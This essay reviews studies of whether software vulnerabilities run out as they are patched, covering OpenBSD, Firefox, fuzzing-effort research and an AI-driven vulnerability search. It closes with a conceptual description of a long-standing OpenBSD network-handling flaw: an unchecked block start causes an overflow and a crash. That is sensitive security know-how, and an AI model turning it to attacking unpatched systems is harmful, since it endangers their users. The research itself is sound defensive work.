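# Do software vulnerabilities run out as they are fixed? The evidence, and what it implies for fixing AI failures

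## What it means for a pool of vulnerabilities to shrink

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break a security rule, such as by reading another person's files or taking control of a machine. Software makers, independent researchers and attackers have searched for these flaws for decades, and makers fix the ones they learn of, mostly one at a time. Researchers still disagree about whether this leaves fewer flaws. The question became more pressing in April 2026, when Mozilla announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an AI model had found in its Firefox browser. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argued that defenders could now hope to find all the rest. AI developers face a similar question because they also correct many failures one at a time.

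### Terms

A bug is any mistake in a program, and most bugs have nothing to do with security. In a 2019 column for USENIX, an association of computer-systems specialists, the security researcher Dan Geer roughly estimated how many do. He assumed that new code has 40 bugs per thousand lines, that one bug in 100 is a vulnerability, and that attackers turn one vulnerability in 200 into a working attack. A program of a million lines would then contain 40,000 bugs and 400 vulnerabilities, and attackers would use two of them. Geer offered these figures as guesses that could be ten times too high or too low.

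Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends on the rule it breaks, and the rule may be unwritten. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) gives the example of a server that translates internet names into addresses. Answering anyone who asks is correct behaviour for a public server but a vulnerability in one that should serve only one organisation.

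An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability. An attacker often needs more than one vulnerability. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker may need one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox. An exploit that combines several vulnerabilities is called an exploit chain.

A patch is a code change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the users who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has not yet issued a patch, usually because it does not know about the flaw. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) list 90 zero-days that they know attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

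Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and each entry in it is also called a CVE. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites estimates that attackers have used about 6 per cent or less of the catalogued vulnerabilities.

People find vulnerabilities by reading code and by running it. The most common automated way of running code to find them is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Mozilla's engineers describe fuzzing as fruitful but uneven, because some code is harder to fuzz than other code. Software makers also use bug bounties, standing offers to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that bounties paid much less than buyers who wanted vulnerabilities for attacks (Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing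 vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*).

### Why the size of the pool matters

The pool is the set of all vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a given time, whether or not anyone has found them. Depletion means that the pool shrinks because developers fix vulnerabilities faster than new ones are introduced.

A pool of vulnerabilities is sparse if it is so small that each fix noticeably lowers the risk, and dense if it is so large that one fix hardly changes it. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, compares removing one vulnerability from six with removing one from six thousand.

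Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* separates the usual case for hunting vulnerabilities into two arguments. The first is that it is better for a defender to find a flaw than for an attacker to find it. The second is that every flaw defenders remove leaves one fewer for attackers to find. This second argument depends on the pool shrinking. If thousands of comparable flaws remain, an attacker who loses one can look for another, so the patch adds little lasting safety. The patch still helps immediately if attackers were already using that flaw.

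Fixing vulnerabilities can also cause harm. Attackers can learn from a public patch where the flaw was, and many users take months to install the patch. Rescorla points out that if nobody would otherwise have found the flaw, disclosing it causes break-ins that would not have happened. A search that shrinks the pool may do enough good to outweigh this harm, but if the pool doesn't shrink, the search needs some other benefit to justify it.

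Spring argues that it makes sense to invest in finding and removing vulnerabilities if few remain undiscovered, but that if the supply is large and lasting, the money does more good in spreading patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in. The size of the supply may also differ between products, so any description of a pool needs to state which software it covers. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) treats vulnerabilities as scarce in a few well-searched programs but effectively endless across all the world's software.

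### A simple model

Let U be the number of vulnerabilities in a program. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the inflow, the number that new or changed code adds each year, and let b be the yearly rate at which searchers find each vulnerability. If the maker fixes every find at once and the fixes add no new flaws, then

dU/dt = η − bU

The left side is the rate at which the pool grows or shrinks. On the right, new vulnerabilities arrive at rate η and searchers remove them at rate bU, so the same effort finds more vulnerabilities when the pool is larger.

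Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, extends this equation with a term for flaws that disappear without being found, as when a developer deletes old code, and separately tracks flaws that have been found but not yet fixed. Faghani tested the model only in simulation, without field data, so it is useful mainly for making the reasoning exact. Rescorla considers the case with no inflow, in which the pool declines exponentially. If it starts with N vulnerabilities, searchers find them at the rate N·b·e^(−bt) after t years.

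The table shows a program that starts with 200 vulnerabilities, both with no inflow and with an inflow of 20 a year. Here b is 0.2, so each vulnerability has about an 18 per cent chance of being found within a year.

| Year | Finds that year, no inflow | Left at year's end, no inflow | Finds that year, inflow of 20 | Left at year's end, inflow of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 164 | 38 | 182 |
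| 5 | 16 | 74 | 28 | 137 |
| 10 | 6 | 27 | 23 | 114 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 102 |

Without inflow, the pool halves about every three and a half years, and searchers eventually run out of vulnerabilities to find. With an inflow of 20 a year, the pool shrinks towards 100 and stays there however long the search goes on, because at that size searchers find 20 vulnerabilities a year and new code adds 20. In general, the pool settles at η/b.

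Searching still helps in that state, because without it the pool would grow by 20 a year. If searchers doubled their effort, b would rise to 0.4 and the pool would settle at 50. Yearly finds would jump from 20 to 40 and then fall back to 20, because finds equal inflow once the pool has settled. The maker would then see the same number of reports as before, even though its exposure had halved.

### Why nobody can read the pool off the finds

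All of these figures for U are assumed. In real software, we can observe only the vulnerabilities that people find, not the whole pool. Forty finds in a year could have come from a pool of 200 if searchers caught a fifth of it, or from a pool of 40,000 if they caught one in a thousand. Zero-days cannot be counted by definition, as Geer remarks in his 2019 column, because somebody has already noticed any flaw that outsiders can count.

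Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of wild animal populations, and Geer's 2015 column uses two of their methods. Removal-capture suits patching well. Biologists catch frogs in a pond for a fixed time, remove them, and then hunt again for just as long. The proportional drop from the first catch to the second estimates the share of the population that the first hunt removed. If the catches are n₁ and n₂, the estimate of the original population is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). In the example without inflow, searchers find 36.3 vulnerabilities in year one and 29.7 in year two, and the formula gives 200, the true figure.

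The method works in this example because nothing enters the pond between the hunts and equal effort catches an equal share each time. Software seldom meets these conditions. If 20 more enter each year, the two hunts yield 38.1 and 34.8, and the same formula gives about 440, more than twice the actual number. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) similarly warns that estimates of this general kind suit stable code and may have little value where a team is changing the code fast.

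Rising effort distorts the estimate even more. If searchers in the case without inflow work a quarter harder in year two, they find 36 vulnerabilities again. The difference between the two catches is then zero, which makes the pool look infinite, although two years of searching have shrunk it by more than a third, from 200 to about 128.

Geer suggests that a steady stream of patches might be a sign of a dense pool, but under the model it could also come from a sparse one. A pool of 10,000 flaws, each with a tiny chance of discovery, can yield 20 finds a year and hardly shrink. A pool of 20 can yield just as many if searchers examine the code thoroughly and new code keeps adding flaws.

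### What depletion should change

If a pool shrinks while effort and methods stay the same, several things that people observe should change too.

As the pool shrinks, reports should become fewer, as in the example without inflow, where they fall from 36 a year to 16. It is less safe to infer a shrinking pool from falling reports, because the equation gives every vulnerability the same chance of discovery. Rescorla defends this assumption as roughly right because different researchers probe different parts of a program, but Schneier stresses that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy vulnerabilities with b at 0.5 and 1,000 hard ones with b at 0.01. Over five years the pool falls only from 1,100 to about 960, but yearly finds drop from about 49 in the first year to 15 in the fifth, a 70 per cent fall that would lead someone watching the reports to think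 the work was nearly done.

The ages of the vulnerabilities that searchers find should also change. If no new code arrives, the average age of the finds rises by a year every year. New code adds young flaws while fixes remove old ones, so the finds shift towards younger flaws. In the example with an inflow of 20, survivors of the original 200 make up 54 per cent of the pool after five years and 24 per cent after ten, and on average they make up the same share of the finds. The old code can therefore keep losing vulnerabilities while the total levels off at 100. A study of only the old flaws and a study of the whole product could correctly report different trends.

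As a pool shrinks, rediscovery, the independent finding of one vulnerability by two or more parties, should become more common. If two searchers each find 20 flaws at random in a pool of 200, they will have about two in common. In a pool of 50, they will have about eight. Rescorla likewise concludes that a pool that does not shrink at all must be practically endless, and that the chance of anyone else finding a particular flaw is close to nil. The prediction that rediscovery will rise assumes that searchers keep finding as many flaws as before. If each flaw instead keeps the same chance of being found, both searchers find fewer flaws as the pool shrinks, and the share they have in common stays the same.

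Bug bounties should yield fewer vulnerabilities for the same work. If hunters found 36 in year one, the same effort would find 16 in year five, so each valid report would take more than twice as much work. The maker would have to raise its rewards or expect hunters to leave for newer programs, and their departure would reduce reports further.

As a pool of vulnerabilities shrinks, exploits should cost more because sellers have to search longer for flaws. Errata Security interprets the market this way, noting that a hacker could earn $1 million for a way into an iPhone in 2016, whereas fifteen years earlier Windows flaws were so easy to find that the US National Security Agency didn't need to pay for them. But search costs are only part of the price. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes a judgement by the research institute RAND that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit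 comes from its value to the buyer and short supply, not labour. Extra layers of defence also raise prices, because an attacker then needs a chain of vulnerabilities instead of just one. Mozilla says that for years its realistic aim was to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers, which a software maker can do without removing any vulnerabilities from the pool.

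## Whether reports of old vulnerabilities decline: the OpenBSD studies

If fixing vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find, reports of them should decline. In 2004 Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems and could not establish one. Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter reported one for the old code in a fifth system, OpenBSD.

### Rescorla's four operating systems

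Rescorla took his data from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, an index of CVE entries that the US standards agency NIST maintained. He tracked reports for individual releases because monthly totals for all software mix products that came out at different times. A release ships with a fixed set of vulnerabilities, so it fits the model without inflow as long as patches add no new ones.

He chose two commercial and two open-source releases and counted the reports in each quarter of their lives. The slope in the table is the change in that count from one quarter to the next. The p-value is the chance of getting a slope at least that far from zero if the true rate never changed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they claim a trend.

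| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Three of the four slopes are negative, but none is statistically significant. Rescorla also found no significant trend when he tried to fit the exponential decline that the simple model predicts, and the Windows counts were too irregular for the fit to work.

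Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by year of entry instead of by product. He used 1,391 of them from many programs and dated each one's entry by the release of the earliest affected version. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only the one for 1999 showed a clear decline. The result for 2000 was borderline, and its p-value fell from 0.057 to 0.045 when he added about 100 vulnerabilities whose versions he had looked up by hand. He took this kind of sensitivity as a sign that he was seeing artefacts of the analysis.

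When Rescorla pooled all the vulnerabilities, the number found did fall with age. He warned that this curve exaggerates depletion, because his data covered only about six years and a product released in 2000 could not yet contain a five-year-old flaw. Even at face value, the curve implies slow depletion. He put the half-life, the time in which searchers find half of the vulnerabilities, at about 2.5 years, although another passage of the paper gives 3.5. His fitted exponential curve gives 2.8 years, and a more flexible curve, in which the chance of discovery changes with a flaw's age, gives 2.3. Depletion was slightly slower for vulnerabilities rated severe in ICAT.

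Rescorla concluded only that he could not rule out a constant discovery rate. His samples were too small to show that the rate was constant. The Solaris slope has a standard error of 0.053, so over the roughly 28 quarters of data, the true trend could plausibly have been anything from a small rise to a fall of about 50% from the first half of the period to the second.

### Dating the flaws in OpenBSD

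OpenBSD is a free Unix-like operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly for that reason. They reasoned that if reports did not decline even there, a decline was unlikely in systems whose developers cared less about security. OpenBSD's developers also publish every change they have made to its code, so outsiders can work out when a flaw was introduced.

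ICAT could not supply such dates. People who report a vulnerability rarely test more than two or three earlier versions, according to *The security of OpenBSD*, so an old flaw can look new. Ozment and Schechter instead started from each patch, identified the faulty code, and traced it back by hand through earlier versions until they found where it first appeared. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date.

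Ozment and Schechter begin their study with version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998. OpenBSD's developers had carried out a large security audit before version 2.2 and fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them, so earlier records were of little use. The study calls version 2.3 the foundation version and the vulnerabilities already in it foundational. Later code changes cannot add to the foundational vulnerabilities, just as they cannot add to those in a single release.

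Over the next 7.5 years and fifteen versions, they counted 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62 per cent) were foundational. That is about the share that the amount of old code would suggest, since at least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version, 3.7, had not changed since version 2.3. The count therefore does not suggest that the old code was worse than the new. The share of old code is probably higher than 61 per cent, because their comparison treated a line as new even if a developer had only renamed a variable in it.

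Half of the foundational vulnerabilities reported during the study took at least 961 days, or 2.6 years, to be found. That figure is a minimum, since any flaw still undiscovered at the end of the study had lasted longer.

### From 58 reports to 28

Ozment and Schechter split the study period into two halves of 1,369 days each. They counted 58 reports of foundational vulnerabilities in the first half and 28 in the second. These add up to 86, one short of the total, a difference Ozment and Schechter do not explain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. If the rate had been constant and the reports independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 tries.

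The Laplace test uses the date of each report instead of two totals. If the rate is constant, reports scatter evenly over the study and their average date lies near its midpoint. If the rate falls, they bunch towards the start and the average comes earlier. For n reports at times t₁ to tₙ in a study of length T, the Laplace factor is

u = (average of the tᵢ − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

The denominator is how far the average would typically fall from the midpoint by chance. A factor below −1.96 indicates a decline at the 95 per cent level. With 87 reports over 7.5 years, reaching that threshold requires an average date about five and a half months before the midpoint. A rough calculation from the number of foundational flaws fixed under each version puts the average about eight months before the midpoint, which gives a factor near −3. Ozment and Schechter found that the decline became statistically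 significant by the end of the sixth year.

Rescorla had run the same test on his four systems. The factor crossed the threshold only at the very end of each series, and he disregarded those results because late reports were likely to be missing from the data.

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how often a system will fail as they remove its faults. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably well. Under this model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day (about one every 20 days) to 0.024 (about one every 42). They also used it to estimate that 67.6 per cent of all foundational vulnerabilities had been reported by the end of the study.

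### How many old flaws remained

If 87 vulnerabilities are 67.6 per cent of the total, the foundation version contained about 129, and about 42 were still there in November 2005.

The figure of 42 is better read as one possible size for the remainder than as a measurement, because it depends heavily on the choice of model. In the simple model of the previous section, the discovery rate falls in proportion to the pool. A fall from 0.051 to 0.024 would mean that 47 per cent of the pool remained, or about 77 vulnerabilities out of an original 164. Musa's model in its standard form has no fixed total, because the expected number of finds keeps growing with the logarithm of time.

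Later data allow a partial check of the model's forecast. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, extended the record to eight years and counted vulnerabilities of the same type that one person found and reported together as a single detection event. He recorded 155 events, of which 97 involved foundational flaws. Developers fixed three of those 97 under versions 3.8 and 3.9, after the earlier study had ended. The model's rate of 0.024 a day implies about four in half a year, so its forecast was about right. But three finds in half a year would be consistent with a pool of either 42 or 77.

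The recount also weakened the original result. In the 2006 data, developers fixed 58 foundational vulnerabilities under the first eight versions and 29 under the next seven. In Ozment's revised data, the figures are 57 and 37. The eight versions span about four years and the seven about three and a half, so the yearly rate fell by 26 per cent in the revised data, compared with 43 per cent in the original. Developers fixed most of the additional vulnerabilities under version 3.5, which was current in mid-2004. Ozment mentions that searchers turned to graphics libraries at about that time and published 22 vulnerabilities in them within three months, which may explain part of the increase.

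Both the Laplace test and the confidence intervals assume that finding one vulnerability does not lead to finding another. Ozment sorted the OpenBSD vulnerabilities by type and concluded that this assumption fails for some types, because once somebody discovers a new kind of mistake, people look for more of the same. When he repeated the Laplace test, the factor again fell below −1.96, but he no longer thought the test suited the data. He concluded that the rate of discovery appeared to be falling but that the evidence was "not statistically significant".

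The size of this effect depends on how clustered the reports are. If the 87 reports came in independent pairs, they would carry about as much information as 43 separate reports, and a Laplace factor of −3 would shrink to about −2.1, still just past the threshold. With clusters of three, it would shrink to about −1.7, which is short of it.

The gaps between reports in the 2006 data suggest that clustering was mild. Ozment and Schechter counted 39 gaps of 25 days or less in the first half of the study and 13 in the second. If reports had arrived independently at each half's average rate, there would have been about 37 and 12. They had already merged closely related vulnerabilities reported within a few days of each other, which removed the most obvious clusters. The decline in the 2006 data probably wasn't just caused by a few early bursts, although the recount makes it smaller.

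### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox. It covers 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 onwards, 114 of which became known after the period that Ozment and Schechter had covered. It also covers 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities, starting with version 4.0 in March 2011.

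They dated the flaws automatically instead of by hand, using a program that looks up when a developer last edited each line that a patch changed. If the lines have different dates, the most recent gives the flaw's minimum age and the oldest gives its maximum. The two dates agreed for only 38 per cent of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 44 per cent of those in Firefox. In November 2017, for example, developers removed a faulty 64-line function. They had last edited 63 of its lines that August, but the other line dated from 17 releases earlier, so the flaw was either a few months old or more than eight years old.

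Using the younger dates, Shi and colleagues report these lifetimes, from the release that introduced a vulnerability to its patch:

| | OpenBSD | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Half fixed within | 477 days | 308 days |
| Three quarters fixed within | 1,156 days | 737 days |
| Nine tenths fixed within | 2,655 days | 1,547 days |

For each release, they also counted the vulnerabilities it contained that were later found, and divided by the lines of code. This density fell almost continuously in OpenBSD and followed a similar course in Firefox, so they concluded that both products become more secure with time. The density in newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend.

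They also calculated the "residual density", which is the number of vulnerabilities present but not yet patched at a given date, per million lines of code. It averaged 3.86 in OpenBSD and 45.94 in Firefox, and it also declined over time in both. They acknowledge that the difference may partly be due to Firefox having far more users and probably more people searching it for vulnerabilities. A product in which people find more vulnerabilities will have a higher measured density even if it contains no more of them.

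The Firefox lifetimes are also too short. Shi and colleagues treated every flaw from before version 4.0 as if that version had introduced it, so no Firefox vulnerability in their data could be more than nine years old, while an OpenBSD vulnerability could be as old as 22. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's test releases help people find flaws sooner, but at least part of the difference in long lifetimes comes from Firefox's shorter record.

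### Why a pool reconstructed from finds always shrinks

The conclusion that the pools declined has a more serious weakness. Shi and colleagues estimate the pool at a past date by counting the vulnerabilities that existed then and that developers later patched. The count for 2012 therefore includes a flaw introduced in 2010 and found in 2015, but omits any flaw that nobody had found by 2020, when the data end. For dates close to 2020, searchers had little time to find the existing flaws, so the estimated pool must fall towards zero even if the real pool did not shrink.

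The simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose inflow matches fixes, so that the true pool stays at 100 throughout. If the data end at time T, the reconstructed pool at time t, with b as before, is

100 × (1 − e^(−b(T−t)))

The table gives results for flaws that are fairly easy to find (b = 0.2) and flaws that are ten times harder to find (b = 0.02).

| Years before the data end | True pool | Reconstructed, b = 0.2 | Reconstructed, b = 0.02 |
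|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 98 | 33 |
| 10 | 100 | 86 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 | 63 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 33 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 2 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the reconstructed pool shrinks every year, although the real pool never changed. Shi and colleagues note that the latest releases they studied may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. If some flaws are hard to find, however, the error also affects much older releases. In 2026, for example, an AI model found an OpenBSD flaw that had gone unnoticed for decades, so any count made in 2020 would have missed it.

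The same bias shortens the measured lifetimes of recent flaws. Shi and colleagues give a median lifetime of 1,073 days for buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, that entered OpenBSD before 2011, and 603 days for those that entered later. Some of this drop must come from the bias, because a flaw from 2015 could appear in the data only if somebody fixed it within about five years, while a flaw from 1998 had 22 years. We can't tell from the two medians how much of the drop comes from the bias and how much from faster discovery.

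Counting the vulnerabilities found per year avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about what existed earlier. Of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 149 were found in the 7.5 years that Ozment and Schechter studied, or about 20 a year. The other 114 were found over the next 14.5 years, or about eight a year. The decline in reports therefore continued well beyond 2005 and extends to vulnerabilities of every age.

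The 114 flaws found later are less useful for checking the estimate that 42 foundational flaws remained. They include flaws in newer code, so they set only a loose upper limit on how many foundational flaws were found. The automatic dating also makes an old flaw look newer than it is if a developer had recently edited a nearby line.

### Why the studies disagreed

Ozment attributed much of the disagreement to the quality of Rescorla's data. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), written before the joint study, he had described the faults of ICAT and tested an earlier version of OpenBSD. Those results also suggested depletion. He later added a note that the larger 2006 data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly.

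However, poor dating cannot explain why Rescorla found no decline. When people test only recent versions, old flaws are not recorded against the old releases that contain them, so reports about those releases seem to decline. This makes depletion look faster than it is, as both Rescorla and Ozment recognised, so better dates should have weakened the case for a decline.

Ozment also identified a fault with the opposite effect. ICAT listed only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, and many from before the CVE catalogue began in September 1999 never received one. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 came out in 1996, so the record probably omits some reports from their first three years, which would make a real decline look smaller. Neither author measured how many reports were missing.

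The amount of data probably also mattered. Rescorla had less than four years of reports for FreeBSD and Red Hat, while Ozment and Schechter found significant evidence of a decline in OpenBSD only by the end of the sixth year. A study of OpenBSD that stopped after three years would have reached the same conclusion as Rescorla's. Even for Solaris, where he had about seven years of reports, his results are compatible with a decline as large as the one in OpenBSD.

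The systems may also have differed. OpenBSD's developers kept auditing old code, much of which descended from Berkeley Unix, which people had been examining for more than two decades. Ozment and Schechter had chosen OpenBSD because it was a favourable case. Rescorla suggested that reports on the systems he studied may have risen at first because more people were starting to use them. A decline in OpenBSD therefore doesn't show that Windows was losing vulnerabilities at the same pace.

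The rate of vulnerability discovery in OpenBSD's old code now looks unlikely to have stayed constant. The evidence for a decline is moderate for the years up to 2005, and the smaller number of vulnerabilities found after that strengthens it. It is still unclear whether the rate declined for the other four systems.

It is harder to say whether the decline in reports means that fewer vulnerabilities remained, since none of these studies measured how hard people were searching. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Ozment and Schechter point out that reports do not record how many people examined the code, for how long or with what skill. Shi and colleagues observed a lull in OpenBSD discoveries between late 2011 and the spring of 2013, which is easier to explain by a change in attention than by a change in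 the code. If the number of people examining OpenBSD's old code halved after 2002, reports could have fallen from 58 to 28 with almost no depletion.

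## How search effort and new methods affect the count

The number of vulnerabilities people find in a year depends on the size of the pool, how hard they search and what methods they use. The simple model combines effort and method in a single rate, b, which rises when people spend more hours, use more machines or find a better way of searching. A higher b increases the count even if the software is no worse.

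### Two kinds of record year

In the earlier example without inflow, searchers find 36 of a program's 200 vulnerabilities in the first year, with b at 0.2. If a new tool makes the search ten times better, so that b is 2, they find 173 in the first year and 23 of the remaining 27 in the second. The new tool removes as many flaws in one year as the old search would have removed in ten, although a count of 173 would look alarming to anyone used to 36.

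The same thing happens if new code adds 20 vulnerabilities a year. Finds jump to 184 in the first year, drop to 42 in the second and then settle at 20 a year. They also settled at 20 with the old search, but the pool now settles at 10 vulnerabilities instead of 100.

A new method may instead find flaws that earlier methods could hardly detect. Suppose a program contains 2,000 vulnerabilities that the old tools always missed, and the new method finds each one at a yearly rate of 0.09. The table compares this case with the other two, again without inflow.

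| | Finds, year 1 | Finds, year 2 | Finds, year 3 | Left after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old search, 200 flaws | 36 | 30 | 24 | 110 |
| Tenfold better search, same 200 flaws | 173 | 23 | 3 | fewer than 1 |
| New method, 2,000 previously hidden flaws | 172 | 157 | 144 | 1,527 |

The two new searches have almost identical first-year counts, although one has found nearly all the flaws it can find and the other only a small fraction. In the second year, the first search's count collapses while the other's stays high. This test only works if people keep searching just as hard and in the same way. Even then, a collapse shows only that few flaws remain that this method can find.

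### Fixes and the people who make them

Economic models of security usually assume diminishing returns, so fixes should become rarer as the remaining vulnerabilities become fewer and harder to deal with. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for this decline in Mozilla's software (including Firefox) and two server programs, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat. They matched published vulnerability reports to the code changes that fixed them, succeeding for 292 Mozilla reports, 66 for httpd and 21 for Tomcat.

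Neuhaus and Plattner found no convincing decline in the rate of fixes. Fixes to httpd had been roughly constant since 2007, and fixes to Tomcat were increasing. Mozilla's rate fell by 93 per cent, from about 1.4 fixing changes a day in 2007 to fewer than 0.1, but its developers had been moving their work to a new code repository, and the data came only from the old one.

They also counted how many different people made fixes in each 12-month period. In Mozilla and Tomcat, this number rose and fell with the number of fixes, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.92 (a value of 1 would be a perfect match). In httpd the correlation was only 0.22.

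The two high correlations might mean that the number of fixes depends on how many people work on security, but the cause could also run the other way. Neuhaus and Plattner think that developers in Mozilla and Tomcat may have to repair their own code, in which case more reported vulnerabilities would automatically involve more people. The move to the new repository may also have raised Mozilla's correlation, because fixes and the people making them would have disappeared from the old repository together.

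The data have other weaknesses. The Tomcat record contains no fixes for vulnerabilities reported before 2008, so it could not show a long decline. Neuhaus and Plattner counted code changes, and one Mozilla advisory needed 85 of them. The people who fix vulnerabilities are often not the people who search for them. Without a measure of search effort, the data can't establish Neuhaus and Plattner's conclusion that the supply of easily fixable vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out.

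### The delay before the first reported flaw

Searchers need time to learn how a program works. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and servers. They measured how long after each release someone first disclosed an exploitable vulnerability in it.

The median wait for the first flaw to be found in a new release was 110 days. In 431 of the releases (62 per cent), this wait was longer than the wait between the first and second flaws. Clark and colleagues call this early quiet period a honeymoon. If the rate of discovery depended only on the flaws present, the first should be found quickly, because a new release still contains all its easy-to-find flaws.

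If people found flaws at a constant rate, each wait would be equally likely to be the longer one, so about 50 per cent of releases would show a honeymoon by chance. The observed share is 12 percentage points higher. The reliability of this difference is hard to judge because one flaw in shared code can be the first found in several releases.

In 77 per cent of cases, the first flaw found also affected earlier versions, so searchers had missed it for at least one release and it was probably not among the easiest to find. The honeymoon was also relatively shorter when the first flaw was in old code than when it was new. Clark and colleagues attribute this to searchers' familiarity with the old code, and suggest that a first find may help people recognise similar mistakes, give them reusable tools or attract other searchers.

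The honeymoon depends partly on which flaws are counted. About 21 per cent of first flaws were already public when the release came out. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median wait fell to 83 days, and the typical first wait did not exceed the second.

If people find vulnerabilities faster as they become familiar with a release, reports can increase early in its life even while the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls. This could have hidden depletion in the four operating systems Rescorla studied, since he followed each one from its release.

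### The rising cost of fuzzing

Effort is easier to measure in fuzzing, because researchers can count the inputs a fuzzer generates. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They did four six-hour runs of one fuzzer on each of 263 programs, which together had 58.3 million lines of code, and 20 six-hour runs of the same fuzzer on each of 25 other programs that contained a known vulnerability.

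Böhme and Falk estimated what more machines would achieve by rescaling the times in their data. If one machine found a flaw after an hour, they assumed that four machines would have found it after 15 minutes. This ignores the time machines lose sharing their results, so achieving the same speedup would take more machines than they estimated.

They found that each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of finds. Finding steadily more vulnerabilities in the same time therefore takes exponentially more machines. Adding machines helps much more with finding the same vulnerabilities again. In the larger set of programs, one machine took almost six hours to make 166 fuzzing runs crash, while 512 machines would have needed less than a minute.

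The explanation is that some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single random input triggers flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the flaws. A fuzzer will almost certainly find a flaw once n is much larger than 1/pᵢ, and will almost certainly miss it while n is much smaller. Doubling n brings flaws within reach that are half as easy to trigger. If the flaws are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 as between one in a million and one in two million, then each doubling finds the same number.

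The tenfold better search in the earlier example found 173 of 200 flaws because all of them were equally easy to find. Böhme and Falk ran a simulation in which the difficulty of finding flaws was spread over 32 doublings. If the 200 flaws followed that pattern, each doubling of search effort would add about six finds, and a tenfold increase about 21. Running the same fuzzer on more machines is therefore unlikely to produce a sudden record in the number of flaws found.

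This also means a fuzzer can stop finding flaws while many remain. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google fixed these, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month, so in practice the attacker could find very few, even if most of the flaws were still there.

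The experiments give less evidence about how quickly a single program runs out of vulnerabilities. The fuzzer stopped at the first crash in each run, so the vulnerability counts show how many programs failed, not how hard it was to find further flaws in the same program. Böhme and Falk did see a similar pattern within individual programs when they measured how much code the fuzzers reached.

The search effort curve also applies only to a fixed method. Böhme and Falk quote a fuzzing researcher, Cornelius Aschermann, who points out that better ways of varying the inputs can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude.

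### The AI searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a search that used a very different method. The researchers gave an AI model the source code of well-known programs and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each run a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

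They ran the model about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that handles network connections. When data go missing, the receiving computer can tell the sender which blocks have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported block was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could cause an arithmetic overflow by claiming that a block started about two billion bytes away. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry and crash.

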